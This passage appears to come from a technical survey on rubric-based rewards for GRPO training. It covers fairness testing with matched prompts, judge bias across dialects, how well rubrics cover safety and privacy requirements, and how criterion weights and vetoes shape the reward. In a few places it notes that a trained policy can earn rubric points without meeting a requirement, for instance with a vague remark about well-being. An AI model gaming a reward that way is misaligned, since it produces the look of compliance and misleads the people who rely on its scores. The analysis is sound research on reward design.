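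Both studies use yes-or-no labels, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such labels can't represent reasonable disagreement about a disclosure. The studies also assume a single kind of recipient, whereas a rubric criterion can name the recipient and the condition for sharing.

### Changing one detail and comparing the answers

A message can reveal an illness without mentioning anything medical. Suppose the model suggests that colleagues send a card when the notes say the employee has a broken leg, but asks them to give the employee some space when the notes say depression. A search for medical words would flag neither message, but a colleague who has seen a few of them could guess which absences involve mental illness. A developer can find this problem by changing only the diagnosis in the notes and comparing the two messages.

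The same method works for fairness. The developer changes the employee's gender or age, leaves the rest of the notes alone and samples several answers to each version. For a criterion $c$, the gap over $K$ matched pairs of prompts is

$$\text{gap}_c=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[p_c(x_k)-p_c(x'_k)\big]$$

where $x_k$ and $x'_k$ are the two versions of prompt $k$ and $p_c$ is the share of answers that meet the criterion. Suppose the criterion is whether the message says that the employee will get their projects back. If 14 of 16 messages do this for a 35-year-old and 10 of 16 for a 61-year-old, the gap is 0.25. With so few answers its standard error is about 0.15, so this could still be chance. Averaging over 100 similar pairs would cut the standard error to about 0.015.

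Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, so the developer should look at their absolute size too. The criterion must measure something on which the answers might differ. If every message includes the handover, comparing handovers won't reveal that the messages about older employees are colder.

Writing the pairs by hand is slow. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) automates the work, starting from 1,508 combinations of a topic, a disadvantaged group and an advantaged group. But not every difference between matched answers is a fault. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, therefore sort 2,582 pairs that differ only in race (Black or white) or gender (female or male):

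| Class | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The answers should match | Cooking instructions | 1,737 |
| The answers should differ | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
| Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

One prompt can belong to two classes, as the manager's request does. Changing the diagnosis shouldn't alter the message to the team, but it should alter what the model tells the manager privately if the new notes suggest a risk of suicide. The developer has to compare each part of the answer separately.

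### Why GRPO misses a gap between groups

GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. If two prompts contain notes that differ only in the person's gender, and the same rubric scores four messages about the man and four about the woman, GRPO does not compare the man's scores with the woman's.

| Employee | Rewards | Mean | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.9 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
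| Woman | 0.7, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

The messages about the woman score 0.3 lower on average, but the advantages are the same in both rows. The gap would close if training raised every score to 1.0, but the update isn't designed to close it. Gaps in qualities that the rubric omits, such as how capable the message makes the employee sound, could persist or grow.

Subtracting a penalty for the gap from every reward wouldn't help, because GRPO also removes anything that all the answers to a prompt share. The reward has to compare the two prompts and also treat individual answers differently. One of the methods that Demir and colleagues tested replaces the usual advantage $\hat A_i$ with

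$$\hat A_i-\alpha\,(\bar r_{-i}-\bar r')\,(r_i-\bar r_{-i})$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar r_{-i}$ is the mean reward of the other answers to the same prompt, and $\bar r'$ is the mean for the matched prompt. The setting $\alpha$ determines how strongly training tries to close the gap. Demir and colleagues used 0.1 with a reward model, but this would barely matter for rubric rewards between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=10$, the values for the man become about +0.64 and −0.56, and those for the woman +1.44 and −1.36. Training still favours the better messages about both, but it pushes harder to improve the ones about the woman.

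A gap can also close because the better-treated person gets worse answers. With $\alpha=30$, the signs for the man flip and training favours the worse messages about him. A developer should therefore track the quality of each group's answers as well as the gap.

### What reward training does to matched answers

Demir and colleagues, most of them at Meta, also measured what happens without such a correction. They first fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on 10,000 conversations that mention no people, then trained it with GRPO on pairs whose answers should match. The reward came from a reward model, and they used rubrics only to evaluate the results. The evaluation rubric covered whether an answer would keep the same substance and tone for the other group, assume the same ability, and avoid unrequested remarks about the person's group.

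Ordinary GRPO made the answers more helpful according to the reward model but lowered their scores on all four of these criteria. To find out why, the team used the reward model to score answers that mention no race or gender under both versions of their prompts. It gave the identical answer a higher score under the white version in 69.0 per cent of comparisons and under the male version in 73.8 per cent. The average difference was about 0.24 points for both race and gender.

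Most of this preference is constant, so it disappears when GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. But answers also earned an extra 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender when scored with the version of the prompt they were written for. This bonus depends on the content of the answer, so training can reinforce it, and the policy can learn to write differently for each group. A rubric judge could introduce the same problem by interpreting "useful" differently depending on who is asking. Separate rubrics for the two versions could also introduce it, for example if one asks for warmth and the other for detail. Using one rubric for both versions prevents this difference in criteria, but the judge could still interpret the same criterion differently for each group.

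The resulting differences can be hard to spot from one answer alone. In one published pair, users who describe themselves as white and Black ask how to reach a long-term savings goal. Only the answer to the white user suggests claiming an employer's pension contributions and paying off expensive debt. The answer to the Black user recommends financial-literacy workshops and loan assistance from community organisations. The model had already received one of the study's four corrections, which made its word choices more similar across the two prompts.

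The best correction swaps the group words in an answer, so that "she" becomes "he", and compares both sets of answers under the same prompt. It gave the highest rubric scores with a similar gain in helpfulness. All the corrections slowed the growth of bias during training, but none stopped it. When the training data also included prompts whose answers should differ between groups, the best correction left the model less accurate than ordinary GRPO on multiple-choice questions that require treating groups differently. On a test of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, it ended with the same gap between groups as ordinary GRPO.

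Whether a model appears to have become fairer also depends on the test. On BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark for stereotypes, the model trained with ordinary GRPO appeared less biased than before, even though its written answers had become less fair.

### A discrimination criterion inside a rubric

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, come closest to testing a fairness criterion as part of a rubric reward. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them, including one that measures discrimination. The judge can't detect discrimination from an unfavourable assessment of a woman alone, because the assessment may reflect her qualifications. It therefore removes the demographic details from the prompt, asks the model again and checks whether the substance of the answer changes.

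This criterion avoids the within-prompt limit of GRPO. Each verdict comes from comparing one answer with fresh answers to the modified prompt, so two answers in the same group can get different verdicts. The drawback is that the model must generate at least one more answer for every check.

The team tested whether rubrics resist biased training data by asking models to choose between two jobs for a person, one held mostly by women and one mostly by men. They altered a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical job, fitted reward models to the labels and fine-tuned language models on the answers each reward model chose. As this share grew, stereotypical recommendations became much more common with ordinary neural reward models, and the bias spread to film recommendations, but the recommendations changed little with the rubric reward.

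Gaebler and colleagues attribute this to the discrimination criterion, which records whether the model treated two people differently but not which one benefited, so a reward model can't use it to learn a preference for stereotypes. This is plausible, but the comparison favoured the rubric. The neural reward models learned only from the job preferences, while the rubric weights were also fitted to unaltered rankings from three other tasks, which probably limited how far the biased labels could move the weights.

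The experiment doesn't show what the discrimination criterion contributed, because the team never changed its weight or removed it. The team also didn't use reinforcement learning, in which a policy could learn to produce answers that satisfy the criterion without being fair. No published experiment seems to have compared policies trained by reinforcement learning on the same rubric with and without a fairness criterion, so evidence that such criteria make a trained model fairer is missing.

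### When the judge is less accurate for some people

A fair criterion can still produce an unfair reward if the judge makes more mistakes on some people's answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on matched texts in White Mainstream English and African American Language. The models agreed with human preferences 4 per cent less often on the texts in African American Language, and often preferred the mainstream versions.

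That study did not score answers against a rubric, but a rubric judge could have the same preference. The manager's rubric gives 2 points for "a warm, professional tone". If a manager and team use African American Language with each other, a judge that rates the dialect as unprofessional would withhold those points from a message written in it. Answers in mainstream English would then score higher than others in the same group, so GRPO would train the policy to stop using the dialect.

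Average agreement can hide this kind of error. Suppose a judge agrees with human experts on 95 per cent of answers in mainstream English but only 65 per cent of those in another dialect. If a tenth of the test answers use that dialect, overall agreement is still 92 per cent. The judge can also be unfair when agreement is equal across groups, if its mistakes are all undeserved passes for one group and undeserved failures for the other. A developer therefore needs to count both kinds of mistake separately for each group.

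Rare faults create a similar problem. The three judges that Demir and colleagues used for their fairness rubric gave identical ratings in 81.0 per cent of cases, but their average pairwise agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most answers had ratings near the top, which made agreement easy. In an extreme case, two judges who each mark 5 of 100 answers as unfair, with no overlap, still agree on 90 per cent of the answers.

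Shan and Shao point out that being respectful in Japanese or Korean depends on forms of address that reflect the relationship between speakers, so a translated criterion about respect may need different instructions for the judge.

### Which standard, and who chooses it

People who want a fair model can still disagree about what to measure. Suppose a company uses the model to write 200 messages, half about employees over 50. The notes describe a long absence for 40 of the older employees and 20 of the younger ones. The model announces a permanent replacement whenever the absence is long. Three common standards give different verdicts:

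- **Demographic parity** requires equal rates for the two groups. The model fails, with 40 per cent against 20.
- **Equalized odds** requires equal rates among employees whose absences are alike. The model passes.
- **Counterfactual fairness** requires that changing an employee's age alone leaves the decision the same. The model passes here too.

A defender of the model could say that it responds only to the length of the absence. A critic could reply that older employees are still twice as likely to lose their jobs, and that the company should find temporary cover. No measurement can settle this disagreement, because it is about what the company owes people who are ill for a long time.

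*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) trains reward models under each of these standards separately. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) uses parity, which requires roughly the same average reward for each group, even though different groups ask different questions. Comparing these averages can reveal that a model serves some groups poorly overall, which matched prompts may miss. But a group that asks harder questions might get lower scores without any unfair treatment. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) instead scores each step of a model's reasoning for bias and gives more weight to decisions with fairer reasoning. This could catch a prejudiced argument for an acceptable decision, but only if the model writes the argument down.

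In the training studies above, researchers and language models made most of these choices. Lan and colleagues had GPT-4 decide which disclosures were inappropriate and used its decisions as the reward. Gaebler and colleagues started from a company's constitution and modelled their test for discrimination on the American legal doctrine of disparate treatment. Demir and colleagues wrote their labelling policy with domain experts and had a language model apply it. They call the resulting labels contestable and plan to release the prompt pairs without the evaluation rubrics, to avoid presenting the labels as settled. This caution is reasonable, but withholding the rubrics also gives outsiders less material to dispute.

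Shan and Shao warn that a rubric can turn one institution's values into what looks like an objective standard. They recommend involving a range of stakeholders in writing criteria and giving people a formal way to challenge and revise them. Before writing criteria for the manager's rubric, a developer could ask employees who have taken long sick leave, their representatives and managers what a team should know. This takes time, and the participants may not agree. If they decide by majority vote, they could also overlook the people with most at stake, such as the few with a stigmatized illness.

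The person concerned can make part of the decision. One employee may want colleagues to know about the cancer, while another may not want them to know about any illness. The clause "unless the notes record consent to share more" allows for both, if the manager has asked employees what they want shared.

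## Measuring which requirements a rubric misses

Close attention to a single prompt revealed the gaps in the manager's rubric, but a developer with thousands of prompts needs a more systematic method. Studying the rubric alone isn't enough, because a list of good criteria doesn't show what its author left out. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, demonstrated this by deliberately damaging 60 expert-written rubrics. In one test, they deleted half of each rubric's criteria, then had five simulated experts vote on whether each remaining criterion was essential. The average vote stayed about as high, because the remaining criteria were as good as before. Merging several criteria into one even raised a separate score for relevance. To find gaps, an auditor needs to compare the rubric with a separate list of what a good answer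 must do.

### Setting requirements against criteria

The second list supplies the rows of a table, with one requirement per row. The requirements can come from a company's privacy policy, from specialists, or from a risk taxonomy, which is a catalogue of the ways a system can cause harm. Whoever writes them should do so before seeing the rubric. For each row, the auditor then looks for a criterion that covers it, meaning that an answer that violates the requirement would fail the criterion.

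| Requirement | Where the row comes from | Kind | Criterion that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the message | Manager's request | Task | "Includes the message" |
| Explains the handover | Team leaders' list | Task | "Says who takes over the work" |
| Has a suitable tone | Company style guide | Task | "Has a warm, professional tone" |
| Keeps the diagnosis from the team | Privacy policy | Privacy | None |
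| Alerts the manager to signs of suicide risk | Clinicians' list | Safety | None |
| Doesn't stereotype the employee | Risk taxonomy | Fairness | None |

The rubric covers three of the six requirements, so its coverage is 3/6, or 0.5. It covers all the task requirements and none of those for safety, privacy and fairness, which is more informative than the overall number. That number also depends on how finely the auditor divides the rows. If the auditor splits the handover row into three (who takes over, from when, and which projects) and the rubric covers all three, coverage rises to 5/8, or 0.63, although the gaps are the same.

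An empty row isn't always a fault. The requirement may not apply to the prompt, as when notes about a broken leg give no reason for an alert about suicide. A general rule that applies to every prompt may also cover the requirement already, in which case the auditor should name that rule in the table. If neither is true, the developer should add a criterion or record a reason for leaving it out. A filled row shows only that a criterion exists. The criterion may still have too little weight, or the judge may apply it badly.

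For a large set of prompts, the developer should calculate coverage separately for each requirement. Suppose 1,000 rubrics all cover five task requirements. Of the 1,000 prompts, 200 also contain confidential details about someone, but only 12 of the rubrics for those 200 have a privacy criterion. Overall coverage is 5,012 of 5,200 requirements, or 96 per cent, but privacy coverage is 6 per cent. Sorting criteria by form, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, wouldn't reveal this, because a privacy criterion would probably go in their category for avoiding something unwanted, which also includes a criterion against inventing eligibility rules.

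*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) builds a table like this automatically for questions about financial research. A model lists everything the question asks for, ties each item to exact words in the question, and maps it to the criteria that cover it. A program rejects the result if any part of the request remains unchecked. The method is good at finding neglected parts of a request, but the manager's request doesn't mention protecting the diagnosis, so that row would have to come from the general principles that experts supply to the system.

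### Recall, precision and novelty

Researchers usually take an expert's rubric as the list of requirements and measure how much of it a machine-written rubric reproduces. Coverage then becomes recall, and a second measure, precision, runs in the other direction:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{reference criteria with a match}}{\text{all reference criteria}}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{generated criteria with a match}}{\text{all generated criteria}}$$

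Measured against the six requirements, the manager's rubric has a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1, since all three of its criteria match a requirement. A rubric can therefore have high precision and still be incomplete. If the manager adds two criteria, "says whom to contact with questions" and "has exactly three paragraphs", recall stays at 0.5 and precision falls to 0.6, although the first addition is useful. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) give credit for such additions through valid novelty, the share of generated criteria that are valid, relevant to the prompt and absent from the reference. Here it is 0.2, because only one of the five criteria qualifies.

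In *RubricBench*, Zhang and colleagues found that five automatic methods recovered between 26 and 54 per cent of the human-written criteria. Between 54 and 76 per cent of the generated criteria matched none of the human-written ones. The method with the highest recall starts from broad criteria chosen by people. Human evaluators didn't make up for the missing criteria. On 100 pairs of answers, they picked the better answer 92 per cent of the time with human-written rubrics and 61 per cent with rubrics from Gemini. One prompt asks for a fetishistic description of a real celebrity's headless body. All three human-written criteria concern refusing properly, but the model-written rubric rewards the requested details and has no criterion for refusal.

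*RubricRAG* replaces the yes-or-no match with a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1. For each of the $m$ reference criteria $r_i$, it finds the most similar generated criterion $c_j$, and counts $r_i$ as missed if even that similarity is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{Missed@}\tau=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\!\left[\max_j s(r_i,c_j)<\tau\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. Invented ratings from 0 to 9, divided by 9, show how much the threshold matters.

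| Requirement | Most similar criterion | Rating | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Message | 9 | 1.00 |
| Handover | Handover | 9 | 1.00 |
| Tone | Tone | 9 | 1.00 |
| Diagnosis withheld | Tone | 2 | 0.22 |
| Response to suicide risk | Message | 1 | 0.11 |
| No stereotyping | Tone | 3 | 0.33 |

At $\tau=0.5$ the missed share is 3/6, which is correct. At $\tau=0.2$ it falls to 1/6 because the request for a professional tone counts as covering both privacy and stereotyping.

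In *RubricRAG*'s results, a model writing rubrics from the prompt alone missed 56.4 per cent of the reference criteria at $\tau=0.2$. Showing it expert rubrics for similar prompts reduced this to 41.2 per cent but raised the share of overly similar pairs of criteria from 12.6 to 17.0 per cent. The shares of missed criteria are hard to compare with those of other studies, since a threshold of 0.2 is lenient when $s$ measures similarity in meaning and much stricter when $s$ counts shared words.

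### How a model decides that two criteria match

All these measures depend on judging whether two differently worded criteria mean the same thing, and a language model usually makes that judgment. Zhang and colleagues instructed their model to match two criteria only if they check the same specific thing and the generated one is not much broader or vaguer than the human one. In practice, the two should accept and reject nearly the same answers. "Respects the employee's privacy" would therefore not match "names no illness, symptom or treatment of the employee", since a judge could pass a message under the first that fails the second. *RubricRAG* requires only a similarity rating from 0 to 9.

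The choice of matching model can matter more than the differences being studied. Qian and colleagues compared criteria that a model wrote as a flat list with criteria it produced by repeatedly splitting broad headings, and used two models to do the matching.

| Matching model | Coverage, flat list (%) | Coverage, split headings (%) | Valid novelty, split headings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.2 | 57.4 | 11.5 |
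| Llama 3.1 405B | 42.1 | 43.9 | 27.5 |

Splitting did better with both models, by 5.2 and 1.8 points. But the two models' coverage figures for the same rubrics differed by 13.5 points, so a coverage figure means little unless the report names the model that did the matching. A developer can compare rubrics by using the same matcher for all of them, and should check a sample of its decisions by hand, particularly on the safety rows.

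Matching criteria by their text can also hide a reversed reward. In an example from *RubricRAG*, a woman in labour at a small rural health post asks what to do about complications. One criterion, which the model wrote from the prompt alone, is that the answer avoids suggesting home treatment without professional care, and it carries −5 points. Under HealthBench's scoring rule, an answer receives the points of every criterion it meets, so the safe answer loses 5. All five of that rubric's negative criteria have this fault. The similarity prompt includes the wording of the criteria but not their points, so the error doesn't show up in the comparison, and the auditor has to check separately that meeting each requirement raises the score.

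### Found by the search, lost in the ranking

A criterion can be missing from a rubric because the writer never thought of it, or because a later step discarded it. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs measured the two causes separately in *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026). Their tasks come from due diligence, the checks that lawyers and analysts make before a company signs a major deal. Each task has an instruction, a set of documents and a reference rubric written by a senior practitioner. One criterion requires a memo's executive summary to state a contract's total value of $43.2 million. The team developed its method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others, which had 5 to 17 documents and 58 to 73 reference criteria each.

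GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that wrote the criteria, searched the documents in five ways:

- It proposed criteria freely from the task and documents, in four separate runs.
- It went through the contracts provision by provision, looking for obligations.
- It followed each person, company or other entity from one document to the next.
- It took each stated fact and asked whether the finished work should reflect it.
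- It returned to its draft criteria and restored missing amounts, dates and clause references.

This produced a pool of 336 to 478 candidate criteria for each task, with an average recall of 0.876. With the three types of task weighted equally, the pool's average recall was 0.872, compared with 0.782 for a single request to the same model. Each new way of searching raised recall by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more candidates in the existing ways raised it by at most 1.5.

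A rubric with 400 criteria would take far too much computation to use as a reward, so Karkehabadi and colleagues next rank the candidates. They convert each candidate into a vector that represents its meaning and score it by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool. The table shows recall for the top-ranked candidates. For comparison, the last column shows recall when each pick is the candidate that covers the most reference criteria still uncovered, which is possible only with the expert rubric.

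| Criteria kept | Ranked without the expert rubric | Chosen with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.445 |
| 30 | 0.243 | 0.816 |
| 60 | 0.349 | 0.876 |
| 100 | 0.531 | 0.876 |
| 200 | 0.722 | 0.876 |

Sixty well-chosen criteria would have covered everything in the pool that matched the reference. The criteria selected by ranking covered only 0.349, which is 52.7 points lower, and coverage was similar on all four tasks (0.315 to 0.373).

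This shows that the ranking was poor, but not that selection is inherently hard. Karkehabadi and colleagues don't report how well a random choice would do. If each reference criterion covered by the pool had three matching candidates, picking 60 at random from an average pool of 390 would give a recall of about 0.35. The 0.876 is also uncertain, because the model that wrote the candidates also decided which of them matched, and no person checked the matches. If it counted too many, the pool covered less than the figure suggests. The sample is also small, with only four tasks from one field.

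For the manager's prompt, going through the notes fact by fact and asking whether the team should learn each one would turn up the diagnosis. Following each person through the notes would turn up what the employee told a colleague on Friday. But the notes don't contain the norms that make these facts sensitive. On one development task, a fifth of the elements the method still missed required knowledge from outside the documents.

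### How filters remove safety requirements

Scoring candidates by similarity to their neighbours favours criteria that the model repeats. Suppose ten candidates for the manager's prompt cover the handover in slightly different words and one covers the suicide risk. The handover candidates are one another's nearest neighbours, so they fill the top places. The suicide criterion has no close neighbour and ranks near the bottom, so a filter that discards the lowest 30 per cent would probably delete it. Karkehabadi and colleagues acknowledge that a rare candidate may be important. When a model pruned the pool, it also removed useful rare criteria.

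A vote among experts can have the same effect. Aich and colleagues use the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975:

$$\text{CVR}=\frac{n_e-N/2}{N/2}$$

where $n_e$ of $N$ panel members consider a criterion essential. The ratio runs from −1 to 1. If a privacy lawyer is the only one of five panel members who sees the danger in naming the illness, that criterion gets (1 − 2.5)/2.5, or −0.6, and a rule that keeps only positive values deletes it. The panel included the lawyer to notice what the others wouldn't, so a single specialist's vote should be enough to keep a criterion in that specialist's field.

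Other filters keep the criteria that best separate a set of sample answers. Qian and colleagues tested one on 750 pairs from *RubricBench*. For each prompt they prepared two strong, two medium and two weak answers, and preferred criteria whose scores varied between answers and on which two judges agreed. Of the revised criteria selected this way, 17.84 per cent failed a check of their validity for the task. Applying that check before the filter removed these criteria, but the filter can still drop a valid criterion because all six answers meet it.

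Safety requirements are especially likely to be in that position. The instructions for the weak answers called for vagueness, omissions and, in one variant, a minor factual error, but nothing dangerous or indiscreet. Suppose 2 per cent of a model's answers reveal a diagnosis. The chance that six answers include no leak is 0.98⁶, or 89 per cent, so the privacy criterion usually shows no variation and the filter would drop it. Yet a run with 16 answers to each of 10,000 such prompts would contain about 3,200 leaks, each of which the criterion could penalise. If training makes leaks more common, the criterion becomes more useful. The filter would also drop it if all six answers leaked, when the problem is at its worst.

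A less severe filter would delete a criterion only when weak answers meet it clearly more often than strong ones, so it would keep criteria that every answer meets. It is safer to exempt the criteria for safety, privacy and fairness from such filters, then fill in the requirement table again after each filtering step to see which rows have become empty.

### Naming a requirement without specifying it

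Lee and colleagues measured how well generated rubrics cover the expert rubrics of three financial benchmarks. A majority of three judge models decided whether two criteria matched. A generated criterion meets the looser definition of a match if it demands the same thing as the expert's, and the stricter one if it also states the same expected value, such as the correct debt ratio. In their system, one model researches each value and another verifies it. They compared it with other methods, including a single direct request to a model; Qworld, which expands a question into scenarios and perspectives; and EvalAgent, which gathers criteria from web pages. The table gives coverage in per cent under the looser definition, then the stricter one.

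| Method | BigFinanceBench | FrontierFinance | Finance Agent Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 65.1 / 32.5 | 46.7 / 32.9 | 87.8 / 46.4 |
| Qworld | 91.8 / 24.1 | 68.1 / 17.1 | 93.9 / 16.9 |
| EvalAgent | 89.9 / 24.2 | 62.6 / 21.5 | 95.3 / 19.3 |
| FinAutoRubric | 77.7 / 60.8 | 44.6 / 40.7 | 93.5 / 80.8 |

Qworld's rubrics seem nearly complete on two benchmarks under the looser definition, but they seldom state the value a judge needs to recognise a wrong answer. Their rankings of eight models' answers also correlated less with the rankings from the experts' rubrics than any other method's did. The rank correlations were 0.42, 0.35 and 0.54, compared with 0.62, 0.51 and 0.68 for FinAutoRubric. Long lists of topics raise coverage under the looser definition without making the scores much more accurate.

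The same distinction applies to safety, although the missing detail is usually an action instead of a number. "Responds appropriately to signs of risk" only names the requirement in the manager's table, while "Urges the manager to have someone check on the employee today" specifies what an answer has to do. An auditor who accepts the first wording will mark that row as covered, and the policy may then earn the points with a sentence about how much the company values well-being. Lee and colleagues haven't tested their rubrics as training rewards, so it is still unknown whether higher coverage under the stricter definition leads to a better policy.

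### When the reference has the same gaps

Recall measures agreement with a reference, and the reference can be wrong. Among the 45 expert rubrics that Lee and colleagues examined closely, three contained a factual error. One states that revenue fell in 2024 in two of Intel's divisions, although it rose in both. A generated criterion with the correct figure would count as a miss. Three analysts compared these expert rubrics blind with FinAutoRubric's, and preferred the generated one in 107 of 135 judgements and the expert one in 21. This shows that low recall may reflect a fault in the reference, but it isn't strong evidence that the generated rubrics are better, because the analysts worked in-house and the two kinds of rubric used different point formats. Tkachenko and colleagues reviewed expert rubrics before choosing their benchmarks and left out many datasets.

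Omissions are harder to detect than errors. If the manager's original three criteria served as the reference, a copy of them would have a recall of 1.0 and still allow the leak. Merging several people's rubrics into one reference can make this worse. *RubricBench* keeps only the criteria they agreed on, so a danger that only one annotator noticed could be dropped. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, had two people check whether the rubric for each of 180 tasks covered the key conditions for success. They judged that the vast majority did, but they could see the full rubric, so they may have overlooked what it lacked.

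Adding a second machine-written list helps less than its recall suggests. On two of the due-diligence tasks, the single request to GPT-5.6 Sol missed 17.1 per cent of the reference criteria and the five-way search missed 10.5 per cent. If these misses were independent, both would have missed about 1.8 per cent of the criteria. They both missed 6.6 per cent, nearly four times as many. Some criteria are harder to find, and the same model wrote both lists. These figures exclude requirements that no expert wrote down.

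Generated criteria that are sensible but match nothing in the reference (valid novelty) offer a partial check on it, because a person can review them and add any that the expert overlooked to the table. In the study by Qian and colleagues, one matching model put the share of such criteria at 11.5 per cent and the other at 27.5 per cent, so a model's classification isn't enough to decide which ones belong. To find requirements that neither experts nor models tend to think of, the developer needs other sources, such as complaints from earlier users and reports of past incidents. The developer can also interview people whom the answers affect, for instance an employee whose manager once told the whole office about the employee's illness.

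## How weights and vetoes decide what a criterion is worth

Suppose the developer fills the empty privacy row for the manager's prompt with the criterion "does not reveal the diagnosis" and gives it a weight of 2. The rubric now covers the requirement, but the answer that reveals the diagnosis still scores highest.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the message | 5 | met | met |
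| Says who takes over the work | 3 | met | not met |
| Has a warm, professional tone | 2 | met | met |
| Does not reveal the diagnosis | 2 | not met | met |
| **Reward** | | **10/12 = 0.83** | **9/12 = 0.75** |

Answer A loses 2 points for the leak but gains 3 for the handover. Every weighted sum allows this kind of compensation. If the new criterion has weight $w$, Answer A earns $10/(10+w)$ and Answer B earns $(7+w)/(10+w)$. The two tie at a weight of 3, and B wins at any higher weight. In general, a criterion decides between two answers only if its weight exceeds the total weight of the criteria that only the offending answer meets. To rank every answer that leaks below every answer that doesn't, the privacy criterion would need a weight above 10, and then a blank message would also beat Answer A.

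GRPO makes a low weight even less useful. In the group with two answers like A and two like B, the advantages were +1 and −1 before the developer added the criterion. At weight 2 they are still +1 and −1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels out the narrowing of the gap. At weight 3 all four answers tie and the policy learns nothing, and at weight 4 the signs flip.

The criterion has more effect if the policy sometimes writes an ideal message, C, which explains the handover and keeps the diagnosis private. In a group of A, A, B and C, a weight of 2 gives advantages of −0.23 for each A, −1.15 for B and +1.61 for C. The update discourages A, which leaks the diagnosis, but it discourages B, which keeps the diagnosis private without explaining the handover, five times as strongly.

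### Why the stated weight can mislead

Many rubrics give every criterion the same weight. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an answer that names the wrong capital of France outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping criteria also distort the score, since an answer can earn credit several times for one recommendation.

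Their remedy is to ask a language model which of two criteria matters more for the prompt, for every pair and in both orders. If the model gives the same answer in both orders, the more important criterion gets a ratio of $\alpha$ over the other. Otherwise the ratio is 1. These ratios form a matrix $\mathbf A$, and the weights are the solution of

$$\mathbf A\,w=\lambda_{\max}\,w$$

with the weights summing to 1, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, for example by going in a circle, the model repeats them.

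Suppose the model rates the message and privacy as equally important, followed by the handover and then tone. With $\alpha=2$, the weights are 0.33 for the message, 0.33 for privacy, 0.20 for the handover and 0.14 for tone. Answer B now beats Answer A by 0.80 to 0.67. But a private message that lacks both the handover and a warm tone scores only 0.66, slightly less than A, because the handover and tone together outweigh privacy by 0.34 to 0.33, though neither does alone.

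The judge also changes how much a criterion counts. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that a criterion's real influence on the average reward is $w_k\Delta_k$, where

$$\Delta_k=\mathbb E[D_k\mid\text{met}]-\mathbb E[D_k\mid\text{not met}]$$

and $D_k$ is the judge's score for criterion $k$. With yes-or-no verdicts, $\Delta_k$ is the judge's pass rate for answers that meet the criterion minus its pass rate for answers that don't. Suppose the privacy criterion has a weight of 4, which should be enough for B to win. If the judge passes 95 per cent of private messages but also 40 per cent of leaking ones, $\Delta_k$ is 0.55 and the criterion acts like one of weight 2.2. With a perfect judge for the other criteria, Answer A averages 0.83 and Answer B 0.77, so the leak wins again.

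Rescaling the scores so that $\Delta_k$ is the same for every criterion can make rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues tried it with known correct labels, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 per cent on another. Dividing by a small $\Delta_k$ also magnifies the judge's random errors on that criterion. Fan and colleagues got better rankings by capping extreme scores, using limits estimated from each group of answers. A correct ranking here means only that answers meeting more criteria come first, so these results don't show which criteria deserve more weight.

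### Minimum scores and vetoes

A developer who wants no compensation at all can use the lowest score on any criterion as the reward:

$$R_{\min}=\min_j v_j$$

With yes-or-no verdicts, an answer then earns 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. A veto is more selective. In *CARE* (2026), the usual reward is multiplied by the verdicts on a set $V$ of hard constraints:

$$R_{\text{veto}}=R\prod_{j\in V}v_j$$

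The table applies these rules to the manager's rubric, with the privacy weight still at 2. In the last column, the message and privacy criteria must be met together, and so must the handover and tone criteria.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Minimum | Privacy veto | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaks, explains the handover | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| B: private, no handover | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
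| C: private, explains the handover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blank message | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

The minimum gives Answer B the same score as a blank message, so if no sampled answer is perfect, the policy learns nothing. A long rubric can cause this even when perfect answers are fairly common. If each answer has an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each of ten criteria, about 11 per cent of answers meet all ten, and about 40 per cent of groups of eight contain no perfect answer.

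The veto preserves the difference between B and C. But if every sampled answer leaks, all the rewards are zero, and the policy doesn't learn to explain the handover. An ordinary sum with a privacy weight above 10 would still rank the leaking answers by their other qualities, so the policy could keep learning, but training would also reinforce the highest-scoring leaking answers.

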